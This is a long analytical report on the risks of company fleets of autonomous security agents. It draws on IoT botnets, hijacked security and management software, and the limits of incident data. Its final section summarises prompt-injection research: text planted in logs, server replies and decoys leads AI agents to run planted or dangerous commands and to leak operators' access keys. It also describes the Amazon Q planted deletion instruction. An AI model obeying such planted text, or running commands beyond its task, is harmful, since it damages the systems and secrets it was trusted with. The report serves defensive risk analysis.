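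Companies that already run attack agents or automatic repair on their devices could provide better evidence by publishing how often the software's own faults disrupt service, how many devices each fault affects, and how long full recovery takes. Comparing these figures with those for ordinary management software would show how much of the problem comes from letting the agents attack and repair on their own.

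Researchers could also deliberately recreate the old faults on a test network. They could corrupt one agent's program, split the network in two for an hour, connect a visitor's laptop and approve a patch that breaks a common application. If the damage stayed within a small group of devices that staff could restore remotely, the failures of Welchia and the Xerox worms would be poor reasons to reject a fleet of security agents. If one corrupted agent could still disable thousands of laptops before the stop command arrived, owning the devices and having consent would have solved only the legal part of the problem.

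## What IoT botnets show about keeping control of a fleet

The worms in the previous section did most of their damage within days or weeks. A fleet of security agents would stay in place for years, during which its operator could change its purpose, lose control of it or abandon it. The longest record of such changes comes from the internet of things (IoT), which includes routers, cameras, TV boxes and other everyday connected devices. These devices are always on, huge numbers of them run nearly the same software, and their owners rarely check what else is running on them.

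### Mirai and the release of its code

The Mirai botnet grew in 2016 by logging in to devices that still had their factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and later peaked at 600,000. In the last months of 2016 it usually controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It also removed competing malware from the devices it entered.

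Mirai's operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it fails. One attack of 620 gigabits per second kept KrebsOnSecurity, the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs, offline for nearly four days (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The operators mostly attacked servers for the game Minecraft, to get the servers' owners to buy protection from a company the operators controlled. They also rented parts of the botnet to other criminals.

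Mirai's creators then leaked its source code, on 30 September 2016 according to Edwards and Profetis (2016). New versions soon competed for the same devices, and the code is still in use. Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, describes a botnet that criminals built on it in 2026. Aisuru, another descendant, had about 300,000 devices in October 2025, when its operators sent 29.6 terabits per second to a test server. That is almost 50 times the traffic that took down Krebs's site. Aisuru was no larger than Mirai usually was, but its operators may have used more than one botnet to send that traffic.

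A company with an attack fleet could lose control of its tools in a similar way without losing control of the fleet. Someone who copies the attack agent from one stolen laptop may be able to use it elsewhere for years, and the company cannot recall that copy. The copy is much less useful if the agent depends on an AI model that runs on the vendor's servers.

### Botnets with protective aims

Other people broke into the same kinds of devices for less harmful reasons. The Carna botnet infected about 420,000 devices in 2012 and used them to measure the internet. Linux.Wifatch, which the security company Symantec described in 2015, tried to protect the devices it infected. It reached tens of thousands of routers and similar devices, removed other malware and told owners to change their passwords. Its copies communicated peer to peer and obeyed only commands its authors had digitally signed. The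 anonymous authors later published its source code, and nobody is known to have used it for an attack.

BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, disabled insecure devices so that no botnet could use them. When its creator, who called himself Janit0r, announced his retirement that December, he claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, but nobody confirmed the figure. BrickerBot left no fleet for anyone to hijack, but owners who had never agreed to this lost the use of their devices.

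### Hajime and its unknown author

The closest parallel to a fleet of security agents is Hajime, a botnet that Edwards and Profetis discovered in October 2016. It infected many of the same devices as Mirai, then blocked four network ports that attackers used to get in. Its author claimed in a message to be a white hat, a hacker with good intentions, who was securing devices. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues tracked Hajime from December 2016 to the middle of 2018 for *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*. They knew of no attack it had launched, apart from breaking into more devices.

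Hajime had no central server. Its copies found each other through the public network used by the file-sharing system BitTorrent. At midnight UTC each day, every copy looked up a signed settings file that listed the latest versions of Hajime's two programs, one for communication and one that scanned for new devices and broke into them. A copy with an old version downloaded the new one from other infected devices.

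This arrangement let one unknown person change almost the entire botnet overnight. When Hajime's author released a new communication program, nearly every copy switched to it soon after midnight. Updates to the scanning program left a sizeable minority on old versions, but the next communication update removed those too. Unlike the agents in the earlier broadcast model, Hajime's copies all checked in at the same time. A defender who noticed a hostile command in the afternoon would have had until just after midnight to stop it.

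Hajime's quiet periods were also a poor guide to what it would do next. The author released no updates between the end of October 2017 and the middle of March 2018, and early in 2018 the botnet held steady at about 40,000 devices. On 24 March the author added a way to break into MikroTik routers, taken from a leak of CIA hacking tools. The average number of active copies rose from 42,674 in the last hour of that day to 71,026 in the first hour of the next, and passed 93,000 a day later. In May the author added an attack on home fibre routers that used a flaw researchers had published ten days earlier, and Hajime reached its peak of 95,746.

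The median Hajime infection lasted about five hours, and around 2,000 new infections appeared every 20 minutes, enough to replace a botnet of 40,000 in about seven hours. Herwig and colleagues suspect that devices often restarted, lost the infection and caught it again, although the differences they found between countries did not fit this explanation well. If they are right, Hajime protected devices unreliably, because they were open to other botnets between infections.

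They also considered how someone could shut Hajime down and found no satisfactory method:

- Owners could patch their devices, but there were too many kinds of device and too many flaws.
- BitTorrent software could refuse to look up the entries that Hajime used, but its author could then move to entries that ordinary users needed and get those blocked as well.
- Defenders could flood the network with fake participants to cut Hajime's copies off from each other, but this would also harm BitTorrent.
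- Internet providers could block infected addresses, but many innocent people share those addresses.

The signature on Hajime's settings file, like the one on Bontchev's signed virus, kept rivals out but gave no protection against the author or anyone who stole or bought the key. The security company Radware points out that Hajime could quickly give its copies new functions. The absence of attacks therefore shows only that the key holder chose not to launch any during the study. A company that holds the keys to its own fleet can change who has them, inspect what they sign and dismiss anyone who misuses them. If only the vendor holds the keys, the company depends on the vendor's good behaviour, much as the owner of an infected router depended on that of Hajime's author.

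### Plans for a defensive botnet

Some researchers have proposed building botnets to protect devices. AntibIoTic, a design by Michele De Donno, Nicola Dragoni and colleagues, would have spread the way Mirai did and then secured the devices it entered. A later version moved the defense to a nearby gateway that monitors the devices, so it no longer needed to break into them. This resembles the option companies have of defending devices from a central system instead of running an agent on each one.

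Shingo Yamaguchi's Botnet Defense System monitors a network of IoT devices and, when it detects a malicious botnet, releases "white-hat" worms that form their own botnet and drive out the malicious one. In Yamaguchi's simulations against Mirai, a strategy that adapted to the state of the network removed almost as many malicious bots as a mass release did, using well under half as many worms.

Yamaguchi's worms delete themselves after a set lifespan, a more flexible version of Welchia's expiry date. This limits how long a forgotten worm can survive. It protects much less against capture, because someone who takes over the command server can act before the worms expire or release new ones with no limit. A short lifespan also removes the network's defender while the original weakness may still be there.

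### How botnets have changed hands

The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026 grew partly by taking over channels that already reached many devices. In April 2025, according to XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?*, a member of the Aisuru group broke into the server that distributed updates for Totolink home routers. Any router that then installed an update could be added to the botnet, so the owners at risk were those who followed the standard security advice to keep devices updated. Aisuru soon passed 100,000 devices, and its operators had to work overtime to manage them.

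XLab, the research lab of a Chinese security company, heard this from an anonymous source, but its own data support the story. On 25 April, someone registered the web address that delivered the malicious code, and about a month later it was among the 700,000 most active in the world. By the time XLab published its account, Totolink's server was no longer vulnerable, but Aisuru still had around 300,000 devices.

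Aisuru also gained devices when US authorities shut down a competitor, Rapper Bot. In August 2025 they charged its alleged operator and seized its control servers. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network company Netscout, told KrebsOnSecurity that the remaining botnets then divided up its devices. Aisuru took more than a quarter of them, according to MEXC, which cited a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Dobbins also said that even a cleaned device generally gets infected again within minutes of going back online.

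KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that criminals used Aisuru in October 2025 to start a new botnet, Kimwolf. It soon had more than two million devices, most of them unofficial Android TV boxes. Kimwolf spread through residential proxies, services that sell access to home internet connections so that customers' traffic appears to come from ordinary households. Its operators exploited these services to send commands to other devices in the same home. A home router normally shields such devices from the internet, and many of them would run any command that reached them.

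Kimwolf's operators also appear to have gained access to the control panel of Badbox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million Android devices. In January 2026 a former associate gave KrebsOnSecurity a screenshot of the panel, which listed seven authorised users. The associate said that one of them was a Kimwolf operator who had somehow added himself. Krebs doubted this until he traced other email addresses on the list to people with apparent links to Badbox. According to the associate, the account would let Kimwolf's operators install their malware directly on Badbox devices, but it isn't clear whether they did.

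If the account is accurate, one unauthorised login may have given Kimwolf's operators access to a fleet about five times as large as their own. A fleet can be dangerous even while its current operators do limited damage, because someone else could take it over. One researcher told CyberScoop that Kimwolf was too dangerous to leave in place in the hope that nobody worse would get control of it.

On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Together they had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. In May, Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator. But Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes how Aisuru's operators tried to recover after the March seizures.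 Their newer software finds its control servers through records on the Ethereum blockchain, which authorities can't seize the way they can seize an ordinary web address.

Devices can also be under hostile control when they leave the factory. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 Google led an operation against x.cpe, a backdoor in the built-in software of TV boxes made by the Chinese company Videostrong. Google is highly confident that Videostrong planted the backdoor intentionally and sold access to criminals. The backdoor could install programs, capture the screen and map the network around the box, and it turned off Android's security checks before installing anything. Google took the control servers away, but the backdoor is still on the boxes and their owners cannot remove it.

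Smaller botnets still use old methods. FlyLegit had about 2,000 active devices in mainland China in September 2026 (IntelFusions, *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS*, 2026). It gets into devices through weak passwords and one of the fibre-router flaws that Hajime adopted in 2018, and it shuts down competing programs on them. Attackers are also still trying to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys equipment (Pogorelec, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, 2026).

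### How a company's fleet differs

A well-run company has most of the protections that these devices lack, but each protection has a weakness that matters for an attack fleet.

| | Devices in the IoT botnets | Laptops in a managed fleet | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Factory-set passwords, or none at all | Individual accounts and signed software | A stolen administrator account or signing key passes the checks |
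| Updates | Rare, and some flaws last for years | Frequent and central | A malicious update arrives just as efficiently |
| Monitoring | Owners seldom look | Sensors and security staff | An attack agent's normal work resembles an intrusion |
| Ownership | Millions of households, with nobody responsible for the whole population | One company that can isolate, erase or replace a laptop | A vendor's channel may reach many companies at once |

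The measures in the first two rows make peer-to-peer spread much less likely in a managed fleet. Mirai would have found few laptops with a factory-set password, and a company that patches within weeks would already have fixed the flaw Hajime used in 2018. These measures do little against someone who captures the control channel. The attack on Totolink succeeded because the routers trusted their update server, as managed laptops do. Signed updates would help if the attacker controlled only the server, because he would also need the signing key.

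A company's greatest advantage may be that it owns its devices. It can disconnect its laptops, change every password and reinstall the software from a clean copy. This could be slow and expensive for 10,000 laptops, but it can end the intruder's control. Seizing a botnet's servers often just leaves the infected devices for another group to take over. After the Rapper Bot arrest, nobody had the right or the ability to repair all of the botnet's devices before rivals took them.

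The two populations also share networks. In January 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported that Kimwolf was surprisingly common in government and corporate networks. A cheap TV box in a meeting room could scan the laptops around it, and Bitsight warns that one infected device can give attackers a way into the rest of a company's network. Attack agents could find such a box before an intruder used it, which counts in their favour, but a central tester on the same network could find it too.

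This evidence doesn't give a usable estimate of *q*, the yearly chance that someone turns a company's fleet into a platform for attack. Researchers count infected devices, but nobody knows how many similar devices escaped, and populations of devices that criminals never captured go unreported. Most of the botnets also tell us little about *q* because criminals assembled them from devices that had no common controller. Only a few cases involve an existing control channel. An outsider captured Totolink's, a rival apparently entered Badbox's, and Videostrong sold access to its own. These are three ways control can pass to someone else, but there are far too few cases to estimate how often it happens.

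The botnets are an equally poor guide to *L*, the loss when a fleet becomes a platform for attack. Their operators mostly want bandwidth for DDoS attacks, fake advertising views and proxies, because a camera contains little else of value. A company laptop holds documents and credentials, so 10,000 laptops could be worth more to a thief than a million cameras. A thief who wants secrets also has more reason than a DDoS operator to stay hidden.

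What happened to Rapper Bot's devices suggests that an attack agent would be safer to lose track of if it disabled its attack functions when its licence expired. If a security vendor closes or a company cancels its contract, some agents may remain on laptops that were switched off or in storage when staff removed the rest. Those agents may keep contacting an internet address that someone else can later buy. If they accept only signed orders, the buyer could not command them unless he also bought the signing key with the failed vendor's other assets.

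## How security and management software has been turned on its users

Mirai and its successors mostly took over devices that nobody was looking after. Company security and management software is a harder target, because professionals run it and its vendors know that attackers want it. Attackers have still taken control of it by exploiting flaws in the products, slipping malicious code into updates and stealing administrators' accounts. These cases are the most direct evidence of how a company might lose control of a fleet of attack agents.

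### Flaws in the protector

On the evening of 19 March 2004, a worm called Witty began to attack computers that ran firewalls and intrusion detectors from Internet Security Systems (ISS). These products inspected packets, the small units in which network traffic travels, for signs of attack. A flaw in the code that inspected messages from the chat program ICQ let a single malicious packet take over the machine. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) notes that some ISS products could be infected just by watching traffic addressed to other computers.

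Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that Witty infected at most 12,000 machines and reached most of the vulnerable ones in about 45 minutes. ISS had announced the flaw and released a fix only the day before. Witty could infect only computers that had ISS's security products, so all of its damage belongs on the left side of the earlier inequality, with *q* × *L*.

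The Witty worm infected 110 machines in its first ten seconds, far more than it could have found by searching at random. Kumar and colleagues traced these machines to a US military base and concluded that the attacker had probably started with a list of their addresses. They speculate that he was an ISS insider, since he seems to have known both where ISS's products were installed and that they had a flaw.

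The equation for random search gives a rough estimate of how much time the list saved. At the worm's peak, the average copy sent 970 packets a second. At that rate, a worm starting from 110 machines would reach half of 12,000 machines in 29 minutes and 95% in 47 minutes, close to what Shannon and Moore observed. Starting from one machine, it would take 58 minutes to reach half.

Witty also destroyed data. After every 20,000 packets, it picked one of eight possible disks at random and tried to overwrite part of it. An average copy sent that many packets in about 56 seconds. On a machine with one disk, only one attempt in eight would succeed, so Witty would overwrite part of the disk about every seven and a half minutes. This gave most copies time to spread before their hosts crashed. After twelve hours, half the infected machines had stopped sending packets, and Shannon and Moore believe this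 was mainly because the worm had crashed them. An error in how Witty chose addresses also left about 10% of the vulnerable machines uninfected.

The Witty worm needed only about 12,000 exposed machines to spread, not many more than the 10,000 in the hypothetical fleet used earlier. Before Witty, users of less common software had thought they were fairly safe from worms.

Caldera, a free platform from the non-profit organisation MITRE, is closer in design to an attack fleet. It imitates known attackers on an organisation's own network. A central server sends instructions to agents on the machines under test. In February 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-27364* (2025) recorded a flaw in the part of the server that builds new agents. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could run programs on it without logging in. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

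MITRE Caldera, a tool that security specialists built to imitate attackers, had a serious flaw in its own control server. An expert quoted in Security Magazine's *MITRE Caldera security advisory warns of maximum severity flaw* said that an attacker who compromised Caldera could go on to compromise systems throughout the organisation. The article describes a vulnerability rather than an actual attack, so it gives no count of compromised devices.

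Attackers did exploit a flaw disclosed that same month in Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system whose server collects reports from agents on each device. The network company Akamai reported in June 2025 that two botnets based on Mirai's code had been attacking Wazuh servers since March. They tried to install their usual malware, which uses a server, like any other infected machine, to flood websites with traffic. Akamai did not say how many servers were captured, and it described no attempt to command the agents connected to them. Criminals who scan the internet for any vulnerable machine may not realise, or care, that a server they capture is connected to agents on many other devices.

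According to Wazuh's advisory, a compromised agent could, in some configurations, exploit the flaw and take over the server. This is more worrying for fleets because an intruder on one laptop might have been able to reach the control channel without stealing a password or moving through other machines first. Flaws in management software remain a common way for attackers to get in. *10 Major Cyberattacks And Data Breaches In 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) lists attacks on management tools from Ivanti and Fortinet among the major incidents of the year's first half.

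### Poisoned updates

The best-known poisoned update came from SolarWinds, whose program Orion manages company networks. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence broke into the system that built Orion and put a backdoor in updates released from March 2020. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature because the attackers had added their code before the company signed them. SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

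The attackers used only a few of these openings. By the White House's count, they compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6% of the customers with the backdoor. This restraint helped them stay hidden for nine months. The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems, in which the intruders had stolen the tools its red team used to test clients.

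A more recent case involves Trivy, a scanner that looks for known flaws in software. Many companies run it automatically whenever they build a program, so it often runs alongside the passwords and keys the build needs. Its maker, Aqua Security (2026), reports that in late February 2026 attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and stole an access token, a secret that works like a password.

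The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. AVID's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised (CVE-2026-33634)* (2026) explains that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also replaced 76 of the 77 labelled versions of a component that runs Trivy on the code-hosting service GitHub, and all seven versions of a related component. The malicious code stole credentials from the builds that ran it.

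The attackers had enough access to replace 76 versions but couldn't alter the remaining one. According to GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*, the team had turned on a GitHub setting on 4 March that prevents changes to published releases, and it published this version afterwards.

batch12, in *Trivy Security Tool Supply Chain Compromised by Threat Actor in March 2026*, puts the exposure at about three hours for the malicious release and twelve for the main GitHub component. How many organisations ran them is less certain. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* cites an estimate of at least 1,000 company environments, but that is an estimate repeated by a security vendor, not a count of confirmed victims.

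Some of the stolen tokens gave permission to publish on npm, a public library of reusable JavaScript code, and the attackers used them to spread a worm. *CanisterWorm* (Likhith, 2026) describes how the worm searched each developer's machine for more of these tokens and used them to publish infected versions of every package they could change. It then spread to other developers who installed those packages. The worm also installed a backdoor through which the attackers could deliver a program that erased machines it identified as Iranian.

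Eriksen detected the worm at 20:45 UTC on 20 March, the day after the poisoned release. *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise* (Eriksen, 2026) lists 47 compromised packages. By 21 March the number of malicious package versions had grown from 29 to 141, according to the security company NopalCyber. These figures don't show how many computers the worm reached. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a similar worm, CanisterSprawl, was spreading through stolen npm tokens in April.

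The Trivy attack therefore began as a broadcast and continued from peer to peer. It also shows how hard it can be to take back a control channel. The poisoned release came eighteen days after the team's first disclosure, and Aqua Security later acknowledged "incomplete early containment".

The July 2025 attack on Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, needed even less malicious code. The attacker added an instruction in ordinary English telling the assistant to delete files, using its own tools and the user's permissions. Amazon then shipped the instruction in an official release of an extension that, according to press reports, developers had installed nearly a million times. Amazon's security bulletin says that a syntax error stopped the instruction from running and that no customer resources were damaged. The company replaced the release within days.

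The number of installations measures the instruction's potential reach, but fewer machines would have lost data, because some developers had not updated and others would have given the assistant too little access to do much harm. The instruction was harmless because of the attacker's own mistake, not because of any safeguard on the developers' machines. Malware already on a device can also take over an AI agent there without a poisoned update.

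### Stolen administrators' accounts

On 11 March 2026, an intruder erased Stryker laptops and phones using Microsoft Intune, the software the company used to manage them. The attack required neither a flaw in Intune nor a malicious update. According to BleepingComputer's *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed*, a source familiar with the attack said that the intruder compromised an administrator's account and used it to create another with the highest level of authority. The intruder then wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC, or from 1 to 4 a.m. at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan.

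If the wiping went at a steady pace, the intruder erased about 440 devices a minute. At that rate, a team that noticed and cut off the console within half an hour would have saved five sixths of the devices. Some employees lost personal data because they had connected their own phones to the service.

The figure of 80,000 comes from one anonymous source. Handala, the Iran-linked group that claimed responsibility, said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems and stolen 50 terabytes of data. Nobody has confirmed either number, and BleepingComputer reported that investigators had found no sign of stolen data. Cybersecurity Dive refers only to "thousands of company devices". Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026) attributes the larger figure to Handala but later states as fact that the attackers erased more than 200,000 devices.

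Stryker's own account also changed. The company first said that it had found no malware, but its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 23 March, said that the intruder had used a malicious file to run commands and hide his activity. The file could not spread. The filing does not say how many devices were affected, and it reports no evidence that the intruder had entered the systems of customers, suppliers or partners.

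Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported that hospitals still had to reschedule some operations because shipments of personalised implants were late. But several Stryker products that ran on Linux or in separate Amazon and Google clouds kept working, much as diversity had spared the Marine Corps from Welchia. The updates say that staff regained access and removed the intruder, but not whether staff interrupted the wiping or it had already finished.

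Forrester's *The Stryker Attack* calls compromises of device-management platforms "rare but not new" and gives two earlier examples. In 2020, attackers used a multinational company's platform to install a program that steals banking details. In January 2026, an attack on the European Commission exposed names and phone numbers. Attackers can therefore use the same access for quiet theft as well as for destruction, which a company is much more likely to notice.

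A vendor's credentials can give an attacker access to many customers' systems at once. Jones (2026), in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*, describes an October 2026 attack on a backup service that IT contractors use for their clients' data. The attacker compromised an application that Microsoft 365 customers had authorised to access their accounts. ConnectWise suspended the service and two connected services, and said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised the backup data. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940, which used an AI agent system to work faster.

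### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty update, not an attacker, caused the most damaging failure of a security fleet. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent the update to its endpoint sensors on Windows machines. The update caused an invalid memory read in the sensor. Because the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is roughly a hundred times the reported total at Stryker, in less than half the time.

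Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Many crashed every time they started, before they could download a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Shoch and Hupp had faced the same problem with 100 Altos. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

Some customers had tried to guard against this kind of failure by running an older version of the sensor until others had tried the new one. This delay applied to the sensor program but not to the frequent small updates that specified what it should detect, and one of those updates contained the fault. A company considering an attack fleet would need to know whether its own settings control everything the vendor can send, including new models and instructions for the agents.

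The outage also gives a rough idea of *L*, the extra loss when a fleet is turned against its users. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It judged that about a quarter of them were affected, so the average loss was a little over $40 million per affected company. The outage was an accident that left the data on the disks intact. A hijacker who copied or erased the data could do much more harm.

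### Reach and speed compared

The table gives confirmed figures where they exist and identifies estimates and claims.

| Case | Reach | Time | What ended it | How harm spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witty, 2004 | At most 12,000 machines | About 45 minutes to reach most targets | Mostly the worm crashing its own hosts | Peer to peer, from a list of first targets |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Fewer than 18,000 customers; about 109 compromised further | About nine months before discovery | FireEye's investigation | Broadcast, then selective intrusion |
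| Caldera, 2025 | No captures in the flaw record | Not applicable | A software fix | Potentially broadcast from the server |
| Wazuh, 2025 | No public count | Attacks seen from March | Fixes protect updated servers | One server at a time |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Nearly a million installations; no reported damage | Days | The attacker's syntax error, then a new release | Broadcast |
| Stryker, 2026 | Nearly 80,000 devices, from one anonymous source; attackers claim 200,000 | Three hours | Unclear | Broadcast |
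| Trivy, 2026 | An estimated 1,000 or more company environments | About 3 to 12 hours | Removal of the malicious versions | Broadcast |
| CanisterWorm, 2026 | 141 malicious package versions by 21 March; computers unknown | About a day to reach that number | No clear end point; a similar worm followed in April | Peer to peer |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million devices | 78 minutes | CrowdStrike withdrew the update | Broadcast, with no attacker |

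Most of the largest cases used broadcast, which supports the earlier conclusion that the control channel matters more than spread between devices. The times in the table are short because they start when the harmful command or update went out, and so leave out the earlier stages of the attack. The SolarWinds attackers were inside the company by September 2019, about six months before the first poisoned update. At Trivy, about three weeks passed between the first theft and the malicious release. Defenders who cannot react within an hour may still have weeks to catch intruders before they use the channel.

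None of these attackers needed a fleet of attack agents, so the risk of an attack like the one on Stryker is part of *B*, the harm a company can expect without the fleet. A fleet would add to that risk if it brought another console, another vendor with a signing key, or another program that, like the ISS products, reads hostile data.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

These incidents prove that people can turn security and management fleets against their owners. They don't show how often it happens. Estimating *q*, the yearly chance that a fleet turns, requires a fraction:

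*q* ≈ hijacked fleets ÷ (fleets observed × years observed).

News reports cover only some of the compromises in the numerator of this fraction, and they don't give the denominator. Forrester names three compromises of device-management platforms from 2020 to early 2026, including Stryker's. If 50,000 organisations ran comparable platforms for six years and these three were the only compromises, the yearly rate would be 3 ÷ 300,000, or 0.001%. If only one compromise in a hundred became public, the rate would be 0.1%. If, in addition, only 5,000 organisations ran comparable platforms, it would be 1%.

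The assumptions are invented, but each is hard to rule out, and together they change the answer a thousandfold. This range includes 0.5%, the break-even point in the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to install a fleet, so the same three incidents could support either decision.

The top of the fraction is also biased towards attacks that people notice. Employees notice when an intruder uses a management console to wipe thousands of laptops, but an intruder who uses the same console to read files may leave no obvious sign. The SolarWinds attackers might have stayed hidden longer if they had not broken into a company whose business is investigating intrusions. Company filings only partly correct this bias, because US rules require listed companies to report cyberattacks only if they are material, meaning important to investors. On 23 March, Stryker still had not decided whether its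 attack met that standard, though it later reported a material effect on its first-quarter earnings.

A clean record can provide an upper limit on *q*, but only with a great deal of data. If each fleet has the same independent chance *q* of being turned in a year, the probability that *n* fleet-years pass without a hijacking is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives, for small *q*,

*q* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

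So 3,000 fleet-years without a hijacking would be good evidence that *q* is below 0.1%.

This calculation fails when fleets share a vendor. If 3,000 companies use one product for a year, they provide 3,000 chances to observe a stolen administrator's password but only one to observe the theft of the vendor's signing key, because that theft would endanger all of them at once. At the same confidence level, ten years without a key theft at one vendor rule out only a yearly chance of theft above about 26%. A vendor's long clean record is therefore much weaker evidence than its number of customers suggests.

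Better data would come from choosing a set of fleets before anyone knows which will have trouble, and following all of them. Cyber insurers are well placed to do this because they know how many companies they cover as well as how many make claims. For each fleet, they would need the number of devices, the vendor, the route of any unauthorised access, how long the intruder had control before anyone noticed, and how many devices were reached. Vendors could add cases that never led to a claim, such as when they cancelled a stolen key in time.

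Measuring the extra risk of attack agents would take longer. Suppose 0.1% of ordinary fleets and 0.2% of fleets with attack agents are hijacked each year. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a study would need about 23,500 fleet-years of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Products such as the one from Picus are too new to provide that much data. Near misses are more common than successful hijackings, so comparing attempted console logins, stolen credentials and blocked commands could show a difference years earlier, if companies with and without attack agents recorded them the same way.

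## Whether AI security agents can be hijacked through what they read

The Witty worm could take over ISS's products only because their code contained a flaw. If an agent is built on a language model, an attacker can also redirect it with text, even when its code is sound. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* explains that this is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, while ordinary programs keep them separate. An operator's command and a sentence in a stranger's email reach the model in the same form, and nothing in its design forces it to obey only the command. The essay therefore advises defenders to assume that some prompt injections will succeed and to limit what an attacker can do afterward.

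### Why security agents are unusually exposed

Security agents routinely read text written by attackers, which an AI office assistant encounters only occasionally. When someone tries to break into a website, for example, the server logs the request, including any text the attacker put in it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that one request can therefore carry both the attack and a message to the AI that later reads the log. The message can reach the AI even if the attacker has no account and the break-in fails. An attacker can also put a message in a suspicious file that the agent will examine.

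Pandey and Bhujang tested whether text planted in artificial logs could mislead GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, when it labelled events, summarised them or recommended a response. The planted text misled it 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% of the time with the best of their simple defences. But these averages include kinds of text that hardly ever worked. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless, while false claims of authority did so 68% of the time without defences. The most effective text against summaries worked 96% of the time without defences and 38% of the time with the defence that did best on average. Attackers will use whatever works, so the higher figures are a better guide to how vulnerable that model is.

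GPT-4o-mini could only give advice in that experiment, but *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that could run commands. Shah gave eight models cloud logs to investigate and intercepted their commands before they could do harm. Each model saw each of 32 planted texts five times. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86% of trials, GPT-4o in 53%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When Shah told the agents to report problems without fixing them, the rate was 2% or less for every model except Llama. This protection is easy to add, but it gives up automatic repair, one of the main reasons for having a fleet.

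Separate filters did little to help. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 texts and Google's detected none, although both detected them when Shah removed the surrounding log formatting.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in 19% of trials it ran some other command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. It did this on none of the harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on poisoned ones (16%), which suggests a problem that doesn't depend on an attacker.

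### Attack tools turned on their operators

In *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, T Y and Nath (2026) argue that existing safeguards suit chatbots, where a person is watching, the input is trustworthy and the output is only text. An attack agent carries out many steps unsupervised, reads replies from its target and turns its conclusions directly into commands.

Researchers first used this weakness as a defence. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that adds decoy services to a machine. When an AI agent attacks a decoy, the decoy replies with instructions meant to waste the agent's time or make it hand over control of the machine it runs on. Mantis succeeded more than 95% of the time against attack agents using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With one type of decoy, it gained control of the most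 capable agent's machine in all 60 runs.

A year later, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used a web server's replies to hijack CAI, an open-source attack tool from Mayoral-Vilches's company. They tried 14 kinds of hostile reply ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91%) succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. The paper also reports a 100% success rate, which counts a kind of reply as successful if it worked at least once. One kind got the agent to send its operator's settings, including a secret access key, to the server. A single hostile server could collect such keys from every organisation whose agent visited it.

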